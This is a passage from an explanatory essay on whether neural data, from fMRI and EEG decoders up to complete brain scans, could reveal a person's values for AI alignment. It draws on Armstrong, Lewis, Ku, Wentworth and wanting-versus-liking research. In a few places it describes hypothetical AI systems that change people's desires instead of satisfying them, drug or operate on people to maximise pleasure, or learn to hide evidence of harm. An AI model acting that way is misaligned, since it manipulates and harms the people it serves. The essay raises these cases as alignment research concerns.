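Brain data can sometimes forecast the choices of people who were not scanned. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used scans of people deciding whether to fund 36 film projects and whether to keep watching 32 online videos. They then asked much larger groups on the internet about the same projects and videos.

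The useful signal came from the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum associated with anticipating something good. Brain activity in the small scanned groups accounted for about 25% of the variation in popularity for the film projects and 22% for the videos, compared with about 10% and under 1% for the scanned people's own choices. Brain activity helped to forecast film funding both among internet users who resembled the scanned group in age, education and similar respects and among those who resembled it least. The scanned people's choices helped only for the users who resembled them.

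Genevsky and colleagues explain this by splitting the value of an option into two parts:

value to one person = part shared with other people + part particular to that person

In their account, activity in the nucleus accumbens reflects an early emotional reaction that many people share. The medial prefrontal cortex later brings in memories and circumstances that differ from person to person. Medial prefrontal activity helped predict each scanned person's choices, but not the crowd's.

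This signal is more useful to a film company than to an assistant working for Maya. It forecasts crowds well because it leaves out much of what is particular to her. If she wants to fund a dull-looking documentary because it is about her home town, a measure of reactions that most people share will probably miss that reason.

The evidence for forecasts from EEG is weaker. Yun, Heaton and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, recorded 28 people watching 14 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*. A difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain during the first ten seconds predicted how interested 497 other people would be in investing. The researchers call their design exploratory. For another of their measures, they estimated that the study had only a 38% chance of detecting even a large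 effect.

*From metric to model* (Ramsøy, 2026) describes a small earlier study that found no significant relationship between the same left-right difference and what people would pay. Ramsøy, who works for a company that sells this kind of research, also reports that when commercial firms measured "engagement" with the same advertisements, their results barely correlated with one another.

### Assistive devices and the decoders of 2026

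Some researchers hope to use value signals to help people who can't easily speak or move. Rouse and colleagues used recordings from two monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that is important in valuing options. They simulated a device that had to work out which juice the monkey wanted and then carry out a series of actions to get it. The device did better than chance, but no monkey used it, because the researchers added the task to existing recordings. They also had to train a new decoder for each session, because the recorded neurons differed between sessions.

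When one reward was much larger, the monkeys picked it almost every time, while the decoder was right far less often. Watching a monkey's hand would therefore have been a better way to learn its preference than using the decoder. A decoder is most useful when a person can't act, or when a device must respond before they act.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes using EEG to guide AI image generators. Ten people looked at generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A decoder predicted their answers from brain activity before the button press and was right 80.7% of the time. In a further test, whenever the decoder predicted dissatisfaction, an AI model rewrote the request and generated another image.

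With one of the generators, GPT-4o, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% for the first image to 92%, though some of the gain may come from having more attempts. The decoder detects only that someone is unhappy with an image. If Maya asked for seven ice cubes and got six, the AI model would have to work out for itself that one was missing.

Language decoders have improved faster. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, asked 35 volunteers to memorise short sentences and type them. Their system got 29% of characters wrong on average using MEG (18% for the best participant), and 65% using EEG. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes a decoder of what people see that works on new people without retraining. A similar decoder for preferences could help people who can't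 press a button, because they can't supply training labels either. In May 2026, HKU Bulletin described three studies with new decoders of consciously experienced emotions.

These advances make it likely that decoders of preferences will also improve. But researchers decoding typed sentences know exactly what the person typed, so they can measure every error. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, explains that inner speech is harder because there is no independent record of what people spontaneously say to themselves, so nobody can pair those words with brain recordings. Jain instead recorded one person silently reading about 240,000 words. The decoder identified words better than chance and kept improving as the training data grew. There is no independent record of a person's values either, and it is less clear what could stand in for one.

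### Reverse inference

Suppose that Leo's ventral striatum becomes active when he sees an advertisement for a gym. That activity alone doesn't show that he wants to join, because one brain area can be active for many reasons. The areas in Donoso's review respond to value, but also to novelty, effort, confidence or anything that grabs attention. Neuroscientists call inferring a mental state from activity in a brain area *reverse inference*, and Russell Poldrack wrote an influential critique of it in 2006.

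Bayes' rule shows how strong the inference is:

*P*(wanting | activity) = *P*(activity | wanting) × *P*(wanting) / *P*(activity)

Say a brain area is active 80% of the time when people want what they see, and 40% of the time when they don't. If Leo wants half of the things he sees in advertisements, activity in that area raises the probability that he wants a particular one from 50% to 67%. If he wants only a tenth of them, it raises the probability from 10% to 18%. The activity is evidence in both cases, but in the second he still probably doesn't want the thing advertised.

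Decoders partly avoid this problem. They usually combine activity from many places, and researchers can measure how often their predictions are right. Poldrack later worked on ways to evaluate and improve reverse inference, and Donoso regards it as difficult but valid. A decoder's measured accuracy applies only to situations like those it was tested in. A decoder that is right about snacks 70% of the time could be much less accurate about gym memberships, because a different mixture of wanting, surprise and effort may underlie the same activity.

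Even a reliable sign of "reward" would not by itself show whether a person wants something or enjoys it, since one can happen without the other. Ramsøy sensibly suggests that if a system only predicts purchases, its makers should describe it that way. They need separate evidence to claim that it measures a mental state.

### What a decoder learns from its labels

A decoder learns to predict labels, which are usually people's choices or self-reports. If those labels misrepresent a person's values, a more accurate decoder will reproduce the error more closely.

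If Leo were scanned every evening before dessert, a decoder trained on what he eats could learn to predict cake perfectly, and one trained on what he says could learn to predict "I want to lose weight" just as well. The two decoders would conflict exactly as his words and actions already do, and his scans wouldn't show whether to use his words or his actions as the training labels.

The table shows what some of the decoders learned to match, and what those labels leave out.

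| Decoder | Labels used in training | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Krajbich and colleagues | Values that the experimenters assigned | What people want when nobody assigns them a value |
| Smith and colleagues | Choices between snacks | Whether people would stand by a choice, for example if they were on a diet |
| Rouse and colleagues | Monkeys' choices between juices | Whether a choice was settled or a passing whim |
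| Zhang and colleagues | Ratings of "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" | Reasons, and what people would think later |

Zhang and colleagues also had people rate each image twice in a row, and discarded the trials in which the two ratings differed. This is reasonable when building a decoder, because unclear labels are of little use for training. But it means that the 80.7% accuracy applies only to trials in which people rated the image consistently. The study has no evidence that the decoder works when people are unsure what they want, which is when it would be most useful.

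Ramsøy, writing about commercial products, points out that a model trained on an unreliable measure of engagement can predict that measure well and still reveal little about whether anyone is engaged. More brain data or a better AI model doesn't help, since both only make the decoder's predictions match its training labels more closely.

### Lies and random errors

Defenders of brain data can reply that a decoder may be more trustworthy than the labels it learned from. People lie and press the wrong button, and a decoder trained on thousands of answers might see past both. This is partly right, and it depends on the kind of error. Write each label as

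label = *v* + *b* + *e*

where *v* is how much the person really values the item, *b* is a systematic error and *e* is a random one that averages out to zero. A decoder that minimises its average squared error will learn, given enough data, to predict the average label for each pattern of brain activity *x*:

prediction = average of *v* given *x* + average of *b* given *x*

The random error drops out, provided that brain activity gives no clue to it, but the systematic error stays.

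Suppose that protecting a coastline is really worth $30 to Maya. In surveys she says about $100 because she likes to seem generous, and her answers range from $80 to $120. A decoder trained on many such answers could end up predicting $100. Its predictions would vary less than her answers, but they would still be $70 too high.

Measuring the brain may not even remove the random part of a choice, if that part shows up in brain activity. When two juices were the same size, Rouse and colleagues' decoder still predicted the monkeys' choices better than chance. They take this as a sign that it detected trial-to-trial changes in the monkeys' sense of value. If Maya is torn between teaching and law, a decoder of this kind might show only which way she is leaning at that moment. An assistant that accepted a job for her on that basis would be acting on the wavering it was supposed to correct.

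The reply is strongest when people lie, because they know the truth and their brains may contain information that their words conceal. Researchers could train a decoder where Maya has no reason to lie, such as on snacks she will actually receive, and then use it to check what she says about the security guard. This would work only if wanting a snack and wanting a guard produced similar brain activity. Khaw and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because activity in the valuation areas matched preferences for snacks but not people's stated values for the environment.

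Sincere mistakes are harder to correct. Fred isn't hiding anything when he asks for the empty box, and Leo may believe he is on a diet. A decoder trained on sincere answers will learn the mistakes along with the values. To correct them, researchers would need to know which answers were mistaken, and that is the normative assumption they hoped brain data would supply.

### Neuroscience as a starting assumption

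Researchers can also use neuroscience to learn general facts about human motivation and give them to an AI system before it observes anyone. Statisticians call this kind of starting assumption a *prior*. It sets the initial probability of each explanation, which the system then updates as it watches and listens.

Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron argue that the emotional systems humans share with other mammals could form part of such a prior. A system might start by assuming that people probably seek food and company, care for their children and avoid pain. It would then learn how culture, reasoning and personal history have shaped these motives in a particular person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research roadmap, considers whether neuroscientists could work out the objectives that guide learning in the brain.

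A prior doesn't require a scan of each user, so it avoids much of the cost of decoding and its threat to mental privacy. But it does require reliable neuroscience, so Sarma, Hay and Safron called for a systematic effort to replicate the most relevant findings first. Ramsøy illustrates the need for replication with a project that repeated 100 published psychology experiments. Only about 36% of the repetitions produced statistically significant results, and the effects were on average about half as large as the originals.

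Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, proposes using brain data more directly, by training AI models on signals from valuation areas alongside the ratings developers already collect. Donoso calls this *reinforcement learning from human brain*, after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because brain data are scarce and expensive, developers would save them for the training steps where they are most useful. Donoso argues that some of these signals are more objective than ratings because they are automatic.

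An automatic signal is not necessarily a better guide to what someone values. Leo's automatic reaction to cake may be what he is trying to overcome. Donoso's own review includes evidence that self-control changes the value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so the reading could depend on whether Leo was resisting temptation at the time. Developers would have to decide which readings to train on.

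A prior from neuroscience has a more modest but safer use. It would give a very low probability to the idea that Leo values nothing or hates everything he does, since no known mammal is like that. It would help much less to distinguish weak will from keeping up appearances, because liking sugar, caring about one's health and wanting friends' approval are all ordinary human motives, and Leo probably has all three.

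## Whether a complete readout of the brain would reveal a person's values

Suppose there were no practical limits on brain measurement. A superintelligent system could scan Leo's brain without harming him, record the state and connections of every neuron, and build a simulation that predicts exactly what he will do next. It would no longer need a decoder trained on his choices or answers, because it could watch each step between his seeing a cake and reaching for a fork. But even if the system knew every cause of what Leo does, it would still have to work out which of those causes reflect what he wants.

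### Scanning people instead of asking them

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Mirrors and Paintings* argues that an AI system should find human values by examining human brains, rather than get its goals from people's descriptions of their own morality. The system might scan the brains neuron by neuron or infer their contents very precisely from behaviour. Either method would bypass what Yudkowsky calls the "noisy, blurry, destructive filter" of people guessing at their own morals. He compares a written description of human values to a painting, which shows only what the painter noticed, so the description will leave out everything people don't know about themselves. Examining brains is more like using a mirror, which reflects whatever is in front of it.

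This argument is strongest when people can't tell what influenced their choices. The shoppers who chose the right-most stockings didn't know that position had affected them, and a complete scan would presumably have shown that it did. The argument is weaker when people report accurately, as the participants in the rental study did when they said how much each feature of a home mattered to them.

Readers of the forum LessWrong argued about the proposal around 2011, in the comments on *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a summary of a philosophy paper about superintelligence. The main critic, who had worked in software testing, asked how anyone could tell that a scan revealed more than introspection. Suppose a scan indicates that the critic really wants to kill their father and sleep with their mother, and the critic denies it. Either the scan has revealed something the critic doesn't know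 about themselves, or the program has a bug. The critic thought the only way to compare scans with introspection was to ask people questions, and that it would take decades of such comparisons before people could trust the scans.

The commenter defending Yudkowsky's proposal replied that its builders should use theory to establish that the system is correct, and test it only where they can, since it has to give better answers than the person where the two disagree, and on some questions that nobody could put to a human. To make sense of this, the critic suggested that the builders could prove that the system is a good scientist, let it design its own scanner and brain models, and spot-check the results. The critic called this "a pretty good argument". The defender thought it was closer to the idea, but admitted to not knowing what kind of system could do this.

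A scientist can test a brain model by its predictions. But as with Leo, accounts that make all the same predictions can still disagree about what the person wants, so this test does not meet the critic's demand for some other check.

Another commenter questioned what a scan could add to a person's life history. Suppose Maya sincerely values loyalty and has been loyal to her friends all her life, but a scan shows that she would care about loyalty much less in some strange situation. She must almost never have been in that situation, or her past behaviour would already have shown this. The commenter asked why her behaviour there should count as her true values when her everyday behaviour does not.

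The scan can predict what Maya would do in the strange situation, but it can't show whether the situation would bring out her values or corrupt them. The prediction is still useful, because a very powerful system could put people in many situations that nobody has faced before.

The system would also have to read brains it had not altered, since it could otherwise satisfy people's wants by changing what they want. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky points out that people who judged the future only by whether they got what they wanted would happily let a machine modify them "to strongly want something cheap". But a system that relied on an early reading would need a way to allow for people who later change their minds for good reasons.

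### Three levels of access

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove the theorem that behaviour fits any set of values, distinguished in 2020 between three things an observer might know about an agent.

| Level | What the observer knows | In Leo's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What the agent does in response to every possible input | What he would eat and say in any situation |
| White-box | Also the algorithm that produces the behaviour | Which circuits affect which others, and how they move his hand towards the cake |
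| Structured white-box | Also what each part of the algorithm is | Which circuit is his desire for health and which is his belief about calories |

A perfect scan gives white-box access and also black-box access, since the system can run the simulation in any situation. In Armstrong's view, people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. They see each other's behaviour, and they have an instinctive theory of how minds work, so they conclude that someone who freezes on a stage is probably afraid.

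Observers have to add something to get from each of these levels to the next. Different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, much as the matrix and wave formulations of quantum mechanics are very different but equivalent. Engineers who model a machine from its inputs and outputs often choose whichever mechanism suits their purpose. Armstrong thinks that a preference for simple mechanisms also works very well here. With a scan, the observer can look at the mechanism instead of guessing.

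Working out what a mechanism in the brain means is harder than finding it. Suppose a scan of Maya's brain, taken while she decides where to eat, shows that her brain assigns two numbers to each restaurant, multiplies them, and picks the restaurant with the highest product.

| Restaurant | Number A | Number B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Italian | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

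Maya goes to the Thai restaurant, and two readings of A and B fit the same multiplication. If A is how likely she thinks she is to get a table and B is how much she would enjoy the meal, then she would rather eat Italian food, and an assistant that could get her a table anywhere should book the Italian restaurant. If A is her enjoyment and B is the chance of a table, the assistant should book the Thai one.

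An observer could even claim that the product measures how bad each restaurant is, and that Maya always picks the worst. The scan shows that her brain picks the restaurant with the larger product, but it doesn't show that a larger product means a better restaurant.

Armstrong describes a more extreme labelling, in which "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass information along and all the rest of the brain is the "action selector". This is the explanation on which Leo values nothing, applied to his brain. It is also simpler than a sensible labelling, because nobody has to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

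### Assumptions that narrow the labels

Armstrong calls the missing ingredients *structural assumptions*. They include his earlier normative assumptions about values and biases, but also cover beliefs and other parts of the mind. The weakest ones concern only how the parts connect. For example, an observer might require that beliefs and preferences both respond to new information and influence the choice of action. This requirement rules out some absurd labellings, but it doesn't distinguish between Maya's two numbers, because they have the same connections.

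A richer assumption is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. If the Thai restaurant calls to say it is full and A immediately drops from 0.9 to 0, A is probably Maya's estimate of her chance of getting a table, since a phone call wouldn't change her taste for Thai food.

The rule has exceptions. Maya's wish to eat at the Italian restaurant could disappear when she hears that the chef has left, while some of her beliefs, such as those about geography, may last a lifetime. The rule works better for things she wants for their own sake, but an observer who already knew which those were would hardly need it. Armstrong treats it as one constraint among many. Other constraints could be that a sudden change in preferences usually comes with a personal crisis, or that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. Enough such constraints would define the concept of preference in so much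 detail that only a real preference could fit it.

People would have to supply these constraints, in the way that they label training examples, because observation can only reveal the mechanism. How many they would need depends on how human minds are organised, and Armstrong describes two possibilities:

- **The optimistic scenario.** A few examples are enough. People might label one case of *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects someone's estimate, as a bias, and add that humans are at least weakly rational. The system would then sort the rest of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases that people would recognise.
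- **The pessimistic scenario.** Beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that even a large number of examples can't separate them. Racial bias seems to be a different kind of thing from anchoring, and may have more in common with a preference. A system that had learned about bias from cases of anchoring might therefore classify a person's prejudice as one of their values.

One of Armstrong's readers defended the optimistic view with the example of a hockey game in which the teams switch ends after the first period. An observer who thinks of each team as trying to score in the other's goal only has to update which goal each team is attacking, while an observer who has only recorded how the players move has to start again. The reader argued that if the idea of preferences saves this much work, an AI system should discover it too.

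Armstrong replied that dividing an agent into the parts that make it easiest to describe is unlikely to be the best way to isolate its preferences. Humans find the division that isolates preferences natural because they have an instinct for reading minds, which an AI system might lack. But he accepted that the two divisions might coincide, and thought the question worth investigating empirically. Language models have since learned from human writing how people attribute beliefs and wants to each other. This favours the optimistic scenario for ordinary cases like the hockey game, but people disagree in their writing about the hard cases.

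Another reader suggested reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. The same preferences should lie behind both, but many biases affect them differently. For instance, people tend to be more impatient when they act than when they judge an action. A system could therefore treat any difference between the two as bias.

Applying this method to Leo, who eats cake but approves of dieting, requires knowing whether he is weak-willed, in which case the bias distorts his eating, or keeping up appearances, in which case it distorts his approval. The reader accepted that the system would still need some explicit labels, though perhaps many fewer. A scan could help by showing which circuits contribute to both his eating and his approval.

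### Whether the brain contains preferences at all

So far, the discussion has assumed that some part of Leo's brain is a preference and that the difficulty lies in finding it. In a discussion of Armstrong's three levels, one commenter questioned this. The brain might contain quantities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, while preferences are something that an observer calculates from them:

preferences = *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*)

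The brain itself would never calculate *f*. Similarly, an economist can work out a country's average income from tax records, but no taxpayer's record contains it. Scanning Leo's brain for his preferences could be like searching those records for one that lists the average.

Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, including when humans interpret each other. A robot's programmer could label its variables, but someone else's labels might be clearer or more useful. He thought preferences might still turn out to be a "natural" category once people had worked on defining them.

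The commenter then noticed that anyone can write a program that calculates a quantity called "preferences" and immediately deletes it, without affecting what the program does. Finding a stored quantity with that label would therefore prove little about whether an agent has preferences, and not finding one wouldn't show that it has none.

Preferences can be an observer's summary and still be a matter of fact, as average income is. But economists can summarise incomes by the mean or the median, and one can rise while the other falls. Someone summarising Leo's preferences must likewise choose how much weight to give his cravings and his considered judgements. That choice is part of *f*, and the scan supplies only *a* to *d*.

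### Radical interpretation

Philosophers studied the same problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asks what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind; he is not proposing a research method.

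His answer is that the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies a set of principles. Two of them matter most for Karl's desires:

- **Rationalisation.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Charity.** Karl should mostly believe and want what a person with his history and evidence ought to believe and want. Roughly, interpreters should expect him to be as they would be if they had lived his life.

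Further principles connect his thoughts to his language. For example, what Karl says should normally express what he believes.

Under the greedy explanation, Leo always wants to do exactly what he is doing, so he has a perfect reason for every action. Rationalisation alone therefore can't rule this explanation out. Charity counts against it, because hardly anyone with Leo's upbringing would want to announce a diet at noon and eat cake at nine, each purely for its own sake.

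Charity is therefore a normative assumption. It depends on what the interpreter thinks people ought to want, so it can be as unfair to unusual people as majority judgement. Lewis reduces this danger by having interpreters consider a person's upbringing and training, so that years of religious instruction could make a monk's desires intelligible. It is less clear how an interpreter would apply charity to someone whose unusual values had no obvious source.

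Lewis believed but did not prove that the right principles would leave no serious ambiguity. If someone found two very different interpretations of Karl that satisfied every known principle perfectly, Lewis would conclude that a principle was still missing. Leo is a difficult case for this view, because weak will and keeping up appearances are both reasonable ways to understand a man with his history. A principle that decided between them would have to include a substantial claim about what people in his position really want.

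### June Ku's program

Lewis's principles are far too loose for a computer to apply. The philosopher and programmer June Ku has tried to make a theory of this kind exact in a project called MetaEthical.AI, which Ku introduced in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019). The program starts with a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It then works out what each person values, roughly as follows:

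1. **Causal fit.** The program looks for decision algorithms that the brain could be running. The states of an algorithm must correspond to states of the brain, and each must cause the next as the algorithm requires. This has to hold for every possible input, including those the brain never receives.
2. **Compression.** Among these algorithms, the program favours those that give the shortest description of the person's behaviour.
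3. **Charity.** It also favours those that make the person coherent and good at pursuing their own goals. The result describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences.
4. **Meaning.** The program then works out what those beliefs and preferences are about. The simplest mental symbols refer to the person's own sensations, and the program builds other meanings from them using logic and causation. "The cause of this sensation" can then refer to something outside the head.
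5. **Rational values.** Finally, the program looks for the person's higher-order criteria, the standards they use to decide what to value or how to make decisions, and works out which values those standards would support.

Charity excludes the explanation on which Leo does everything because he hates it, since that makes him as irrational as possible. The greedy explanation, on which he always gets exactly what he wants, is harder to exclude because it makes him perfectly rational. Compression helps little, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the programs for such explanations are only slightly longer than the program for the simplest explanation that fits. Excluding the greedy explanation therefore depends mostly on causal fit, which requires the greedy preferences to match something that really happens in Leo's brain. Armstrong's example of beliefs and preferences as mere pipes suggests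 that a match could be easy to find unless the program also includes a detailed account of what a preference is.

The final step does the most to separate Leo's values from his habits. Suppose one of his standards is that he shouldn't keep a desire he has only because of an advertisement. Ku at first tried to extract standards like this from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think the brain is too messy for this. The later version simulates many ways the person's thinking could continue. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own standards, and less to those in which their values changed for unrelated reasons, such as noise or mere association. It then combines the continuations into a ranking of outcomes, somewhat as a parliament combines its members' views.

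One reader asked how the program can distinguish a distortion from a genuine value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. This definition leaves the decision to the person instead of the programmer, but it works only if the earlier steps have found the right standards. If the program wrongly classifies Leo's fear of his friends' disapproval as a standard about how to live, it will derive the wrong values.

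Another reader pointed out that the rankings used in the voting show which outcomes someone prefers, but not by how much. The program therefore can't use them to decide whether to choose a middling outcome or a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed, and said the continuations would probably have to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

Nobody could run the program on a human brain. It assumes unlimited computing power as well as the complete causal model. Ku compares it to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could implement. When a commenter doubted that anyone knew how to compute some of the steps, Ku replied that only the exact measure of simplicity is impossible to compute, and that an approximation could replace it. The computation needed for the rest would still grow extremely fast. Ku had written automated tests for about 42%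 of the program's procedures, mostly the easier ones.

These assumptions make the program unusable in practice, but they help locate the problem. Even with all the data and computing power it needs, the program still requires a principle of charity, a theory of meaning and a definition of distortion, which Ku had to choose from philosophy. Ku says that someone who disagreed with one component could replace it with a different theory. Two versions of the program could therefore infer different values from the same brain.

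### Desires about things outside the head

One of Ku's critics used a thermostat to argue that what is inside a person's head can't determine what even a correctly labelled desire is about. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and closes a switch. That switch could turn on a heater, which keeps the room from getting too cold, or an air conditioner, which makes a cold room colder. Nobody can tell what the thermostat is for without following the wire to the device it controls.

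The critic thought that human desires work the same way. A superintelligent system that first met a person with a wire stimulating the brain's pleasure centres might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met people living as their distant ancestors did, it might conclude that humans value nutritious food and healthy babies. The brains would be much the same but connected to different surroundings.

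Ku replied that a simple system like the thermostat refers only to its own sensory states. People can refer to outside things because they reason about the causes of what they sense, and a scan can detect that reasoning. Ku also distinguishes what a concept means from what it happens to pick out. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to the same animals, yet they mean different things. On this view, a concept is a rule that picks something out in any possible world, and the brain contains the rule even though the thing itself is outside the brain.

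Fred's wish for the diamond fits this account well. His brain contains a rule something like "whichever box has the diamond in it", which picks out box B in the actual world.

The critic accepted much of this but asked who would find the interpretation a better explanation. A being that could predict every particle in Fred's brain would have no use for "wants" or "beliefs", because it could already predict everything he would do from physics. The critic would therefore want to tell such a being to model people by people's own standards for what counts as a want. Ku holds that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role, whether or not anyone needs to describe them that way. Both positions require someone to specify the role, which can't be done from physics alone.

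In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a related difficulty he called the *pointers problem*. People care about things in their own model of the world, including many that they never observe directly. In one of his examples, an AI system shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place somewhere the pictures don't show. The person rates the two worlds about equally, although they would be horrified to learn of the genocide. If the system shows pictures of the graves and the person objects, it may learn only that people dislike seeing evidence of genocide.

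In mathematical terms, the person chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[*u*(*X*) | *a*]

Here *u* measures how good things are, *X* stands for the things in the person's model, and E is the average that model predicts. The function *u* applies to *X*, not directly to the physical world or even to what the person sees. The AI system has its own model, built from different parts, and must work out which of those parts correspond to *X*.

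Suppose Maya wants her grandmother to be happy. In Maya's model, happiness is a hidden cause of her grandmother's smiles and cheerful phone calls. The system's model is far more detailed, and in it contentment, politeness and the effects of a sedative can all produce the same smiles. Maya would reject the sedative if asked. But she may never have thought about whether calm acceptance of a lonely life counts as happiness, in which case her concept may not determine an answer.

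A person can also value something that doesn't exist. Say Maya's aunt keeps a shrine so that her late husband's spirit will be at peace. A perfect scan could reveal this wish, but if there are no spirits, an accurate model of the world would contain no spirit for the wish to be about. The system might protect the shrine because it is the nearest real thing she cares about, because it comforts her, or because keeping it is her way of honouring him. These reasons would lead to different decisions if a flood threatened both the shrine and her photographs of her husband. More detail about her brain might show which of these aims she would accept as a substitute for her original wish, but the system would first have to assume that her acceptance is the right test.

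### What inner access adds

A complete readout would still give the system a lot of information about Leo that his behaviour doesn't. The table shows what the readout could add on four questions and what the system would have to assume to use it.

| Question | What the readout adds | What the system must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Does Leo believe that he is on a diet? | What he expects to eat tomorrow, and whether he plans around it | A belief is a state that responds to evidence and guides plans |
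| Does he talk about dieting to please his friends? | Whether imagining their reactions causes him to say it | People's motives are among the causes of what they do |
| Does he like or hate the outcomes he picks? | How his brain compares them | People mostly pursue what they value |
| Is his craving for cake one of his values? | How the craving arose, and how he reacts when he reflects on it | Some rule for which motives count as his own |

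Almost everyone would accept the assumptions in the first three rows. A system that made them could detect a lie, correct a false belief like Fred's, and often tell weak will from keeping up appearances. A system working only from a record of behaviour would need assumptions of its own to do the same. This is an advantage over today's decoders, which can only reproduce the labels that people give them.

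The last row is different because people disagree about the rule. Some would count every strong and lasting desire as one of Leo's values, while others would count only the desires he endorses.

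## Preferences that conflict within one person

Suppose a system scans Leo's brain, makes every assumption that most people would accept, and correctly finds that he craves cake and also sincerely wants to lose weight. These findings still don't determine what the system should serve him for dessert.

In 1984 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky warned against thinking that people have well-defined wishes and only struggle to express them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) quote him in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." They add that no possible world can satisfy incoherent preferences, which gives a powerful system one more reason to change people's desires instead of satisfying them.

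### Wanting something and liking it

People usually want what they like, but the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. *Wanting*, in their sense, is the pull towards a reward, and *liking* is the pleasure of getting it. Wanting depends on the mesolimbic dopamine system, which starts near the base of the brain and sends signals to the nucleus accumbens and other areas.

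Much of the evidence comes from rats. They can't describe pleasure, but their faces react differently to sweet and sour tastes, so researchers use their expressions to measure liking. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2005) review the experiments in *From neuroscience to public policy*:

- Stimulating or suppressing the dopamine system did not change how much rats liked a taste. Even massive damage to the system left liking intact.
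- An injection of amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens made rats want a reward more, but they didn't like it any more than before.
- Rats that received dopamine-blocking drugs eventually stopped eating.
- In people, similar drugs did not reduce the pleasure that users reported from amphetamine or nicotine.

In related experiments that began in 1954, rats could press a lever to stimulate this system directly. They pressed it 5,000 to 10,000 times an hour, ignored food, water and mates, and put up with painful shocks to reach it. By the standard of revealed preference, they valued the lever more than food, water or mates. The other experiments suggest that the pressing measured only how much they wanted the stimulation.

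Recordings from monkeys suggest that the dopamine system normally works as a forecast of reward. At first it fires when a reward arrives. Once the monkey has learned that a signal comes a few seconds before the reward, the system fires at the signal instead, in proportion to the size of the reward. If the experimenter then increases the reward, the system still fires at the signal by the old amount, then fires again on delivery in proportion to the increase.

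Berridge and Aldridge connect these findings to four quantities that psychologists distinguish: how good a person predicts something will be, how strongly they are drawn to choose it (wanting), how good it is when they have it, and how good they remember it being. They argue that a cue can raise wanting alone. Say Leo expects cake to be a 5 out of 10, enjoys it at 5 and remembers it as a 5. The smell from a bakery might raise his wanting to 9 and leave the other three numbers unchanged.

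His choice at the bakery would reflect the 9, which is how much he wanted the cake. If somebody asked him the next day whether it was worth it, his answer would reflect the 5, which is how much he liked it. Brain data could in principle separate wanting from liking, but a decoder trained on his choices would learn the 9, just as his choice reflected it.

Muehlhauser and Helm explain why it would be risky for a system to follow liking instead. They cite research describing pleasure as a "gloss" that certain small brain regions add to a sensation, so a system told to maximise pleasure could use drugs or surgery to make Leo enjoy lying on the floor. And when he judges that his health matters more than dessert, he isn't reporting a pull or a pleasure.

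### A hidden utility function

Perhaps one part of the brain already makes the judgements a person would endorse. Muehlhauser's *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* explores this idea using work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, in which at least three systems value a person's options before the brain makes a choice:

- The *model-based* system plans. It predicts where each action would lead and how good the result would be.
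- The *model-free* system remembers how well each action has worked. A rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese would, if it relied on this system alone, keep pressing after somebody poisoned the cheese. The system stores a value for pressing the lever and has no record of why pressing was good.
- The *Pavlovian* system has built-in responses, such as approaching food. In one experiment, food moved away when animals approached it and came closer when they retreated. They could not help approaching.

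Muehlhauser suggests that, on reflection, people might reject their habits and reflexes as approximations to planning that take less computation. What remained might look like a usable utility function. He admits that nobody knew how the habit, reflex and planning systems combine, or whether the planning system has coherent values.

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the proposal because it would make the problem much easier. He expected that somebody would throw away the other two systems and then hear, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" One reader similarly worried that if much of people's fun comes from habit and instinct, they might not enjoy a world built entirely to their plans. Another pointed out that natural selection has only acted on the systems' combined output, so there is little reason to trust any one of them by itself.

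These objections are convincing. Maya visits her aunt every Sunday, partly from habit. A planner that valued only her aunt's company and her own free time might conclude that a monthly visit and some phone calls would be enough. The planner could be right about poisoned cheese and still miss what the habit means to her.

The brain probably doesn't divide so neatly either. Several readers objected that planning and habit are mixed, as when somebody plans a route to avoid a place where they once had a bad experience. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a later attempt to explain values through brain systems, denies that people maximise a utility function at all and calls the neuroscience of values highly contentious.

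### When a choice is a mistake

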